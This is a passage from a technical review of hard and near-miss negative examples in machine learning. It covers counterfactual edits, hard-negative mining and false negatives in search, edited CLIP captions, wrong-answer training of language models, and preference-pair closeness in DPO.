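| Edited examples added | 88.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| Edits and gradient supervision | 91.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| Edits and gradient supervision on random pairs | 52.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

On reviews and tweets, gradient supervision added 0.8 to 2.5 points to the gain from the edits, and using random pairs instead ruined the model, so the direction of the edits clearly mattered. On MNLI, gradient supervision more than reversed the harm from the edits, but random pairs achieved three quarters of that recovery. Most of the recovery may therefore have come from a general restraint on the model, or from chance, rather than from the direction of the edits.

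There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that gradient supervision fixes myopia. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so if every edit changes the verb, the penalty pushes the model to rely more on verbs. A neural network can have different gradients for different examples, which lets it learn from varied edits, but the penalty still doesn't push it to use features that nobody edited.

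*Counterfactual Gradient Alignment* (Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from gradient supervision in a similar small network trained on 500 film reviews. Accuracy was 75.8% with gradient supervision and 75.4% with ordinary training. When only half the reviews came with an edit direction, accuracy with gradient supervision fell to 53.9%.

Erskine and colleagues also tried a looser penalty, which mainly discourages the model from becoming more confident in the old label as the input moves towards the edited version. On news articles with four possible topics, this raised accuracy with 500 examples from 69.1% to 75.3% or 77.8%, depending on the language model and method used to write the edits. It still worked when half the articles had no edits. On film reviews, however, it scored only 67.6%, well below ordinary training. For the text tasks, they didn't include a model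 trained on twice as many labelled examples, so the gain on news may be no larger than extra articles would have given.

Fan and colleagues' method deals with the missing features more directly. In their linear analysis, a suitable average of a classifier trained on the original data and one trained on incomplete edits is closer to the ideal classifier than either alone. Their training objective therefore treats original and edited examples as two environments and favours rules that work well in both. It also encourages the model to represent the two members of a pair similarly, except in respects that affect the prediction.

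With human edits, this raised RoBERTa's average accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% on reviews from other sources and from 71.0% to 72.7% on MNLI. The largest gain, from 81.6% to 87.5%, came with one set of automatic edits to film reviews. But RoBERTa scored 90.3% when trained on the unedited seed reviews alone, so adding those edits lowered its accuracy even with the improved method.

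## How close is too close for a hard negative?

So far, people or programs have made most of the close negatives by editing a seed example. Developers of search engines and image models usually search existing data for hard negatives instead, which is called hard-negative mining. Mining takes little effort and can supply extremely close negatives, but the closest ones sometimes make the model worse.

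### How a contrastive model learns

These models turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare embeddings to measure how similar two items are. A search model, for example, should give a question and the passage that answers it similar embeddings, and give other passages different ones. In each training step, the model receives an item, one match and several negatives, and adjusts its embeddings to reduce the contrastive loss:

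L = −log [ exp(*s*<sub>+</sub>/*τ*) / (exp(*s*<sub>+</sub>/*τ*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>/*τ*)) ]

Here *s*<sub>+</sub> is the item's similarity to its match, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is its similarity to negative *i*, and *τ* is a setting called the temperature. The loss is small when the match is much more similar to the item than any negative is. Reducing the loss pulls the match closer to the item and pushes the negatives away.

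The loss does not push all negatives equally. Its derivative with respect to *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is proportional to exp(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>/*τ*), so a small difference in similarity makes a large difference to the push. With three negatives, the shares are:

| Negative | Similarity | Share of the push, *τ* = 0.1 | Share of the push, *τ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.7 | 98.2% | 60.6% |
| Further away | 0.3 | 1.8% | 27.2% |
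| Distant | −0.1 | 0.03% | 12.2% |

At the lower temperature, the distant negative might as well not be there.

The loss therefore concentrates on hard negatives automatically, but only if training includes some, and random sampling rarely provides them. MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions, comes with 8.8 million passages. If ten of them were close to a given question, a random sample of 4,096 passages would include at least one of the ten less than 0.5% of the time.

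### From object detection to face recognition

*Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) credits Sung and Poggio with introducing hard-negative mining. Object detection needed it because a detector checks windows of many sizes at every position in an image. One photograph without a car can supply about 100,000 negative examples for a car detector, nearly all of them easy.

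*Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (2010) analyses a version of mining that keeps a small working set of examples. The program trains a detector on this set, then searches the remaining data for examples that the detector gets wrong or only just gets right. It adds some of these, may drop easy ones, and repeats the process until it finds no new hard examples. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues proved that, for a support vector machine, this procedure ends with exactly the same boundary as training on all the data, because examples on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin add nothing to the loss.

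Mining therefore saved computation here, but it did not produce a better boundary than the full data would have. Using the hardest negatives was also fairly safe, because a window from a photograph without a car can't show a car.

Face recognition was less forgiving. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network on triplets, each with two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. If *d*<sub>+</sub> is the squared distance between the two matching embeddings and *d*<sub>−</sub> is the squared distance to the stranger, the loss for a triplet is

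max(0, *d*<sub>+</sub> − *d*<sub>−</sub> + 0.2)

The stranger therefore has to be further away than the match by a margin of 0.2. Schroff and colleagues found that choosing the hardest strangers early in training could make the network collapse, giving every face the same embedding. They avoided this by choosing semi-hard negatives, which are further away than the match, but by less than the margin.

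The formula suggests why this works. Suppose *d*<sub>+</sub> is 0.5 and the hardest stranger is at 0.3. The loss is 0.4, but if the network collapses, all distances become zero and the loss falls to 0.2. With a semi-hard stranger at 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and collapse would raise it to 0.2.

Schroff and colleagues had another reason to avoid the hardest examples in the whole training set. Mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate them. If two photographs of one person carry different names, each counts as a negative for the other even though they show the same face. The researchers therefore looked for negatives only within batches of about 1,800 photographs.

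### Experiments that vary the difficulty

*Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* measured how much negatives of different difficulty contribute to learning. The network learned, without class labels, to match two altered views of the same image among a large pool of other images. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could name the object in a picture from the network's embeddings.

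Training on only the hardest 5% of negatives lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. The drop was 15 points when training on only the next 5%, and 47 points for the 5% after that. Training on only the easiest 95% lowered accuracy by about 5 points, so easy negatives have some value in large numbers.

The researchers also removed some of the very hardest negatives. The table gives accuracy in percent:

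| Negatives removed | *τ* = 0.07 | *τ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.78 | 67.48 |
| Hardest 0.1% | 66.25 | 67.64 |
| Those in the hardest 0.1% that show the same class of object | 66.43 | 67.67 |
| Those in the hardest 0.1% that show a different class | 63.69 | 67.38 |

All of the harm came from images of the same class, which are false negatives here. Equally close images from other classes helped at the lower temperature, where removing them lowered performance by about a point. At the higher temperature, which spreads the push more evenly, neither kind of image made much difference.

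*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) makes the difficulty of negatives adjustable. Its method weights negatives by exp(*β* × similarity), so *β* = 0 treats them all equally and a large *β* concentrates on the closest. It also estimates how much of the loss's negative term comes from examples of the same class and subtracts that amount. The estimate is rough because, without labels, the only examples certain to share an image's class are altered copies of that image.

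Compared with ordinary sampling, the method raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the image dataset STL10 and by 3 points on CIFAR100. On CIFAR10, the gain was small and disappeared when there were many negatives. The method also trained faster on STL10, where it took 60 passes through the data to reach the accuracy that ordinary sampling reached after 400. This reduces computation, but not the number of examples needed, since both models were trained on the same images.

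Increasing *β* further did not always help. But when Robinson and colleagues used labels to supply true matches, which also makes the correction for same-class images more accurate, accuracy rose with *β* and then levelled off. Like the removal experiment, this suggests that a negative is too close mainly when it is likely to be a false negative.

### The wrong passages that are right

False negatives are common in document search because annotators can't read every passage. They check a few candidates for each question and mark the ones that answer it. In MS MARCO, they marked an average of 1.1 passages per question, and training treats the other 8.8 million as wrong.

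Unmarked right answers do little harm when negatives are chosen at random, because random negatives almost never answer the question. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes two common sources of mined negatives, the top results of a keyword search and the top results of the model being trained. But both the search and the model are meant to find right answers, so the better they work, the more unmarked right answers they return.

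For *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) read the top passages that their search model returned for 100 MS MARCO questions but that were not labeled as answers. About 70% of these passages answered the question or were highly relevant. One question was how many kilohertz there are in a megahertz. The second-ranked passage gave the meanings of "kilo" (a thousand) and "mega" (a million), but it would have counted as wrong in training.

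To filter out such passages, they used a second model that reads the question and a passage together. This is more accurate than comparing two separate embeddings, but too slow to run on millions of passages. They kept a passage as a negative only if this model scored its relevance below 0.1 out of 1. For the kilohertz question, one surviving negative was a passage about processor speeds that mentions megahertz but doesn't answer the question. When they checked the second model's confident labels by hand, more than 90% were right.

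The results below use MRR@10, which scores a question 100 if the first marked passage is at the top of the list, 50 if it is second, 33 if it is third, and so on down to tenth place.

| Training negatives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 33.3 |
| Random and mined, unfiltered | 26.0 |
| Random and mined, filtered | 36.4 |

Unfiltered hard negatives were worse than none, while filtered ones raised the score by about three points. The true benefit of filtering may be larger, because the test labels also leave some right answers unmarked, and a model loses points for ranking one of those first.

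*Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports a 12.1% benefit from dealing with false negatives on MS MARCO, based on comparing RocketQA's final score with an earlier system's. The comparison doesn't isolate that benefit, because RocketQA also used a different pretrained model and extra training questions.

Unfiltered mining doesn't always do this much damage. *Condenser* (2021) reports that unfiltered hard negatives improved its search models, including one based on ordinary BERT. The mined passages came from a different search model, which may have found better negatives. Another way to limit the risk is to avoid the closest passages. According to *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), the SimANS method samples passages ranked near the marked answer that are neither too hard nor too easy, much as FaceNet did with strangers' faces. This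 needs no second model, but it must also discard some close passages that really are wrong.

### Relabelling with language models

Language models can now check mined negatives one by one. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for passages wrongly marked as negatives (false negatives) in six training datasets, then used the more capable GPT-4o to recheck the questions it flagged. By their counts, 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO examples (67%, though the paper's text gives 56%) had at least one false negative. The share was 33% in Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and 3% in a set about scientific papers.

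They then trained search models on different versions of the data and tested them on 16 datasets from the BEIR benchmark. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages appear near the top.

| Treatment of false negatives | E5 (110 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Drop every question that has one | 0.506 | not tested |
| Drop only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.502 |
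| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Relabelling worked best for both models. It helped more on the seven datasets whose sources were absent from training, where E5's score rose from 0.425 to 0.445. Some of the benefit may come from the extra positive passages, since dropping the false negatives removes the same errors but helped E5 less and Qwen not at all.

These gains are much smaller than the ten points that filtering recovered in RocketQA, though the measures and the amount of contamination both differ. Of the examples in which Thakur and colleagues found false negatives, 77% had only one or two, and an MS MARCO example has 25 hard negatives on average. For comparison, they had already gained a point (0.01) on BEIR by discarding eight of the 15 original training datasets.

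In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a middle category between positives and negatives. They had an open model, Qwen3-32B, copy out any part of each passage that helped answer the question, then rank these extracts. A mined passage became a positive if its extract ranked above the marked answer's. If it ranked lower, they dropped the passage from training when it contained something relevant and kept it as a negative only when it contained nothing relevant.

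This raised the BEIR score of a search model based on Mistral-7B from 0.546 to 0.554. E5's reported score rose from 0.508 to 0.521. But E5's starting scores match those of Thakur and colleagues to three decimal places on all 16 datasets, so they may come from that earlier paper. If so, other differences in training could account for some of E5's gain.

The results depended heavily on the labelling model. When the smaller Qwen3-8B did the labelling, E5's score fell to 0.501, below its score with no cleaning. Of the ten negatives mined for each question, the smaller model relabelled 3.1 on average and dropped 3.9, while the larger one relabelled 1.6 and dropped 2.2. The smaller model probably discarded many useful hard negatives and turned others into false positives.

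Even good labelling models disagree with people about these passages. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.373 between Qwen3-32B and people, and 0.390 between GPT-4o and people in the earlier study. One training question is whether Latin Mass Magazine or Saveur is about food. GPT-4o marked a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*, as relevant. That passage is an excellent hard negative, so relabelling it as relevant teaches the model being trained the opposite of what it should learn.

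### When the model learns to spot the edit

A close negative can also do harm when its label is correct, as happened with the caption-matching models mentioned earlier. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learns to match images with captions but is bad at detecting small changes to a caption. Several groups therefore trained it further on captions made false by replacing a word or swapping two words. Their models were much better at choosing the true caption over the false one.

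*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* made this test harder by adding a harmless rewording to each pair. For a picture of brown grass, the false caption was "blue grass" and the rewording was "chestnut grass". The model now had to score both true captions above the false one. The table gives accuracy in percent for captions with a replaced word or phrase:

| Model | Original caption beats the false one | Original and rewording both beat it |
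|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| DAC-LLM, trained by another group with hard negatives | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| CLIP trained with hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 |
| CLIP trained with hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| People | 97 | 97 |

On the original test, DAC-LLM appears to be 26 points better than plain CLIP. When the test also counts harmless rewordings, its lead shrinks to 2.1 points. On average, DAC-LLM scored the rewordings slightly below the false captions.

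During training, almost every caption with a small edit was false. A model could reduce its loss by relying on signs of editing, a spurious feature, without working out whether the edit made the caption false. The edited film reviews carried less of this risk because some edits turned positive reviews negative and others did the reverse, so signs of editing did not reveal the label.

The last two trained models in the table show the effect of hard positives. The researchers had a language model write a harmless rewording of each of 591,753 training captions and added these to an equal number of false captions. With hard positives, the model ranked the false caption between the two true ones in 16.9% of cases, down from 21.0%. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on the harder test but fell by 4.9 points on the original test, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have concluded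 that hard positives made the model worse. The improvement may be partly due to the extra data, since the model with hard positives trained on 50% more captions.

Ordinary paraphrases were a poor substitute for small edits that preserve meaning. When another group added freely reworded captions to its hard negatives, accuracy on the harder test barely changed for replaced words (44.5% to 45.0%) and fell from 61.6% to 45.4% for swapped words. A free paraphrase doesn't look like a small edit, so it doesn't teach the model to stop treating small edits as errors.

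The rewordings also had to cover each kind of edit. A model trained only on swapped words scored 51.6% on replaced words, compared with 58.0% for one trained on both. A model trained only on replaced words scored 55.6% on swapped words, compared with 61.1%. But the tendency to give edits low scores did spread from one kind to the other, since models that had seen only false replacements also gave low scores to harmless swaps. Each kind of edit in the negatives therefore needs its own harmless counterpart.

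The balance mattered less as long as both kinds of caption were present. With hard positives in the data, accuracy on replaced words was 49.8% with no weight on hard negatives, 55.5% with a quarter of the normal weight, and 58.0% with the full weight.

Before training the main model, a developer can check for this shortcut by training a small classifier on the captions alone. If the classifier can tell true captions from false ones, the main model can probably also do so without using the images.

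## Do language models learn more from plausible wrong answers than from obvious ones?

The search and image models described so far learn by comparing items. A language model that writes answers usually learns by imitation. Developers train it to make good answers more probable, and it may see no wrong answers until the last stage of training. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested what wrong answers add and whether Winston's preference for near misses also applies to language models.

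### One adapter for right answers and one for wrong ones

They trained two adapters for Mistral-7B, a language model released in 2023. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. One adapter learned from science questions with right answers and the other from the same questions with wrong answers. Both learned by imitation, so the second learned to give wrong answers.

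To answer a multiple-choice question *q*, the method scores each option *a* by the difference between the two log-likelihoods and picks the option with the highest score:

score(*a*) = log *p*<sub>right</sub>(*a* | *q*) − log *p*<sub>wrong</sub>(*a* | *q*)

One training question is "Which substance is a compound?", with the options sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water. Suppose the first adapter gives "salt water" a log-likelihood of −1.0 and "table salt" −1.2. Used alone, it would choose salt water, which is a mixture. If the second adapter gives them −0.6 and −1.5, subtracting its values from the first adapter's leaves −0.4 for salt water and 0.3 for table salt, so the two adapters together choose table salt.

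The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 used for training and 1,172 for testing. The second was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Untrained | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
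| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

On ARC-Challenge, most of Mistral's gain came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, where accuracy rose nearly 15 points in only eight more training steps. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average.

The models in the last column saw twice as many examples as those in the column before, but the extra examples can't explain much if doubling the right answers does so little. Hamdan and Yuret also ran a version with no right answers, using the untrained model in place of the first adapter. Its results were close to those of the full method and well above those from training on right answers. This comparison holds the number of examples fixed, although the wrong-answer method still has the advantage of using two models for each question.

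### Salt water, energy requirements and playing the piano

To find out whether the kind of wrong answer matters, Hamdan and Yuret trained the second adapter on three different sets:

| Kind of wrong answer | Example for "Which substance is a compound?" | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | salt water | another option for the same question |
| Irrelevant | reduce the energy requirements | a wrong option for a different science question |
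| Unrelated | is playing the piano | a wrong answer from a different test, such as HellaSwag |

The plausible wrong answers worked best, adding 15 points to the 66.3% accuracy reached with right answers alone. Unrelated wrong answers raised accuracy to about 70%. All three versions used the same adapter for right answers, and the learning curves compare them at equal numbers of wrong answers. So about four of the 15 points would have come from any text, and the other 11 depended on which wrong answers were used.

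Surprisingly, an unrelated wrong answer such as "is playing the piano" helps with chemistry questions. One possible explanation is that some phrases are probable whatever the question. An adapter trained on unrelated answers learns to rely little on the question, so its score mostly measures how common a phrase is. Subtracting that score removes common phrases' unfair advantage.

Hamdan and Yuret also measured how training changed the probability of different answers to the test questions. The first adapter made right answers more probable and irrelevant ones less probable, but it hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong answers. The second adapter made plausible wrong answers much more probable and irrelevant ones somewhat more probable. It also made right answers less probable, although its training had included none, so it separated right answers from the plausible wrong ones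 that the first adapter had confused with them.

Hamdan and Yuret argue that wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't have taught the model much science. They think the model already contained the right answers, and that the wrong ones trained it to favor accurate answers over those that merely sound right.

### Could the adapter be recognising the style of wrong answers?

The second adapter may instead have learned how exam writers word their wrong options. The training and test questions come from the same collection, so wording that gives away wrong options in training would probably also do so in testing. Such a spurious feature would not help the model judge answers from anyone else. Having the model write its own answers could test this, but the two-adapter method is hard to use for anything except ranking options.

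Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested how much the answer options reveal without the question. They gave four language models only the options from ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU (a large set of exam questions). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter.

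Some of this success came from reasoning. A reader who sees the options "sodium, chlorine, table salt, salt water" can guess that the question is about compounds or mixtures. Balepur and colleagues asked a model to guess the missing ARC questions and then answer its own guesses. They examined 43 sensible guesses that had led to the right option, and 42% of these had the same meaning as the original question.

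Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained the model Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, so wrong options written by a language model seem to be easier to recognise.

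The irrelevant answers on ARC-Challenge partly test the style explanation. They are also wrong options from science exams, so an adapter that learned only the style of such options should have learned as much from an irrelevant one like "reduce the energy requirements" as from a plausible one like "salt water". The adapters learned less from the irrelevant answers, so the relation between the question and the answer must matter. They could still be using a shortcut based on that relation, for instance if wrong options repeat words from the question more often than right ones do. Testing the adapters on options from different writers would help settle this.

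### HellaSwag's machine-written endings

The style explanation is much more convincing for HellaSwag, because people wrote its right endings and OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the wrong ones. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (*HellaSwag*, 2019) knew this could be a problem. On an earlier test of the same type, BERT scored 86.7% normally and 74.8% when it saw only the endings.

To build the HellaSwag test, researchers trained BERT to tell human endings from machine ones, replaced the machine endings it caught easily, and repeated the process many times. People also removed machine endings that seemed realistic, since these might have been acceptable answers. On the finished test, BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%.

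This process selected negatives that were hard for a 2019 model, but not for later ones. Chandak and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model on the endings alone, and it scored 87%, more than the untrained Mistral-7B scored when given the whole text.

Few of these endings are near misses to a human reader either. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 public test items, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. Gemini found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of items and language errors in the wrong endings of 68.6%. One ending recommends improving the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". When the researchers removed the text that the endings were supposed to continue, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same.

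An adapter trained on such endings learns to write like an early GPT model. Subtracting its score from the score of an adapter trained on human endings produces a detector of machine-written text. Such a detector could account for much of Mistral's improvement from 84.7% to 96.3%, so the HellaSwag result is weak evidence about near misses, and the ARC-Challenge result is better evidence.

### Wrong solutions that look right

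A model may write pages of reasoning before it gives a wrong answer to a maths problem, whereas a multiple-choice option is only a few words long. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write wrong solutions that look right, and used those solutions as negative examples for other models.

They first trained a scoring model to rate correct solutions above incorrect ones. Then they trained the generator, which was based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The reward reversed the usual goal:

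- A properly formatted solution with a wrong answer earned between 1 and 2 points. It earned more if the scoring model rated it highly and if another language model judged the reasoning to be sound in form.
- A properly formatted solution with the right answer earned at most 0.5.
- A badly formatted solution lost a point, so the generator could not succeed by garbling its answers.

The generator's solutions received scores close to those of correct solutions. Most of their mistakes were errors of knowledge, such as a misremembered theorem in an otherwise orderly argument, whereas ordinary failures contained mostly errors of logic.

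Di and colleagues then started with three models already trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. They paired each model's correct solutions with wrong ones and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In one condition the generator produced the rejected solutions, and in another they were ordinary failures obtained by sampling.

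The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven tests, five in maths and two in science. The averages were recalculated from the individual scores because the published averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary failures added | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Plausible wrong solutions added | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

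Models scored 1.2, 5.0 and 0.9 points higher with plausible wrong solutions than with ordinary failures, mainly because the ordinary failures made every model worse. The plausible solutions raised scores by only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points compared with adding nothing. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, but these scores don't support that figure.

Two of the models trained on ordinary failures scored 21.2% on GPQA, a four-option science test on which guessing gives 25%. A score below guessing may reflect a problem with answer format. On the five maths tests alone, models trained on plausible solutions still scored higher than those trained on ordinary failures, by 0.6, 3.3 and 1.1 points. The most impressive single gain was Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 11.0% to 14.7% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems. That is about one more problem solved per attempt.

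The paper doesn't report how many pairs each condition used, so the number of examples may have differed. The source of the wrong solutions also differed. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, learned to prefer its own solutions to those of a Qwen model, and it could have done so partly by recognising Qwen's style.

A second experiment avoids the problem of different sources. Di and colleagues removed parts of the generator's reward one at a time and used the resulting solutions to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this time without earlier reinforcement learning. Training on solutions produced with the full reward raised the model's average on the maths tests from 33.3% to 34.5%. Training on solutions produced without the scoring model's rating lowered it from 33.3% to 32.3%, so plausibility made a difference of about two points.

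When the reward no longer required a wrong answer, the average fell to 27.0%. Some of the "rejected" solutions were then presumably correct, and so false negatives. This is the main danger of asking for very plausible wrong answers. When the requirement was in place, an automatic check of the final answer prevented it. Without such a check, a generator rewarded for plausibility could easily produce right answers labelled as wrong.

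### Grid puzzles with a broken rule

*DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is unrelated to the science questions also abbreviated ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In such puzzles, a wrong answer can differ from the right one by a single broken rule, like Winston's false arches. Yang and colleagues made wrong grids in three ways. They altered the correct grid directly, for example by shifting everything or adding random specks. They reversed part of the program that produces the correct grid. They also had GPT-5.4 edit the program to do something as close to the opposite as possible.

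Three models that had already learned from correct grids were then trained with DPO to prefer the correct grid to the wrong one. Across six sets of puzzles, accuracy rose by 2.48 points on average. This figure is probably too high, because it counts only the kind of wrong grid that worked best for each model and puzzle set. It also depends heavily on one small set, apparently of 46 puzzles, where one model's gain of 8.7 points amounts to four puzzles. Without that set, the average gain is about 1.7 points.

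Wrong answers that broke the rule in an intelligible way did not clearly help more than randomly damaged ones. On the original puzzle set, reversing part of the program raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average, the same as random specks and swapped cells. Among the direct alterations, changing the shapes of objects raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points across five of the puzzle sets, compared with 1.7 for the random changes.

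However, Yang and colleagues used 15,000 pairs for direct alterations of the original puzzles and 6,000 for reversed programs. Reversed programs may therefore teach more per example, but only a test with equal numbers could show it. The study also lacks a control in which the models receive the same amount of extra training on correct grids, and it does not compare near negatives with distant ones, because even a grid with random specks is almost identical to the right answer.

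The study helps answer a question that Hamdan and Yuret could not, whether wrong examples improve the answers a model writes or only its choice among them. The full system generates many candidate grids and selects from them. After training, the models solved 4.6 more puzzles per set on average. About 2.2 of these came from generating a correct grid that had been missing, and about 2.4 from selecting a correct grid that had previously lost to a wrong one. But the models barely improved when they had to answer without search, reranking or extra training on each puzzle. Llama-3.2-3B went from 12.4% to 12.6%, and Qwen3-4B stayed at 23.5%.

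### What happens when training pushes an answer down

DPO lowers the model's probability for the wrong answer relative to that for the right one. An example suggests why plausible wrong answers might make better negative examples. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40, a plausible wrong answer 0.50 and an absurd one 0.10. If training halves the plausible answer's probability and the other two answers share the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities, the right answer rises to 0.60 and becomes the model's first choice. If training halves the absurd answer's probability instead, the right answer rises only to 0.42 and the plausible wrong answer rises to 0.53, so the model still gets the question wrong.

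Real training may not spread the probability so evenly. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes earlier work showing that one training step against an answer moves probability towards whichever other answer the model already rated most likely. This helps if that other answer is right, but if it is another plausible mistake, the step makes that mistake more likely.

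They examined whether this effect lasts through a whole training run, in which the model usually learns from right answers too. They recorded the fully trained model's answers to new prompts, then returned to earlier points in training and calculated

*δ* = ∇L<sub>final</sub> · ∇L<sub>wrong</sub>

Here L<sub>final</sub> is the loss on those final answers, and L<sub>wrong</sub> is the part of the training objective that lowers the probability of wrong answers. Learning from wrong answers is moving the model towards the answers it will eventually give if *δ* is positive, and away from them if *δ* is negative.

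When a model learned only from negative examples, *δ* stayed positive throughout. In DPO, the result depended on the prompts. On prompts like those in training, the chosen answers had most of the effect, and the rejected ones did not clearly steer the model. On related prompts from a different dataset, the chosen answers steered the model early in training while the rejected ones held it back, and later these roles reversed. Removing either type of answer while it was holding the model back made the model's answers worse.

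In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own fresh attempts, the negative examples worked against the positive ones throughout and never moved the model in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative examples keep the model trying alternatives.

These results suggest that the value of a wrong answer depends partly on when it is used in training. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving more weight to chosen answers early in DPO and more to rejected ones later. The models they trained this way won more comparisons on a standard test of chatbot answers than the same models did after ordinary DPO. They did not vary how plausible the rejected answers were, so the experiment doesn't show whether near misses in particular should come late.

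## Should the two answers in a preference pair be close or far apart?

In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns only from the differences between the two answers in each pair. Answers can be close in wording without being close in quality, and vice versa. A corrected copy of a faulty solution looks almost the same as the original but is much better, while two good essays by different writers may have hardly a phrase in common. Studies that seem to disagree about close pairs have often measured different kinds of closeness.

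### How DPO learns from a pair

DPO starts from a simple model of preference. Each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward *r*, a number that measures its quality. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer *y*<sub>w</sub> to the rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub> is

P(*y*<sub>w</sub> preferred) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)),  where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

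Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The older approach is to train a separate reward model on such comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high rewards. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, realised that the language model's own probabilities can serve as the reward. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give the formula:

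*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* [log π(*y* | *x*) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)] + *β* log *Z*(*x*)

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and *β* controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. If *m* is that difference, the DPO loss for a pair is

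L = −log σ(*m*)

and each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

*β* σ(−*m*) [∇ log π(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) − ∇ log π(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*)]

The factor σ(−*m*) is the weight of the pair. At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when *m* reaches 2 and rises to 0.88 when *m* drops to −2, which can happen if training on other pairs has favoured the rejected answer. DPO therefore gives more weight to hard pairs automatically, much as the contrastive loss does to hard negatives.

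The expression in square brackets shows why close wording might help. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If two answers share their first 100 words, the terms for those words cancel, so the pair trains only what comes afterwards. If the answers have no words in common, no terms cancel, and training has to adjust the model's tone, length, layout and content all at once.

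### The case for close wording

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that irrelevant differences between two answers make it hard for a model to learn why one is better. Winston's program had the same trouble when a near miss differed in several ways. The paper's method, CLAIR, takes an answer from the model in training and has a stronger model improve it with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

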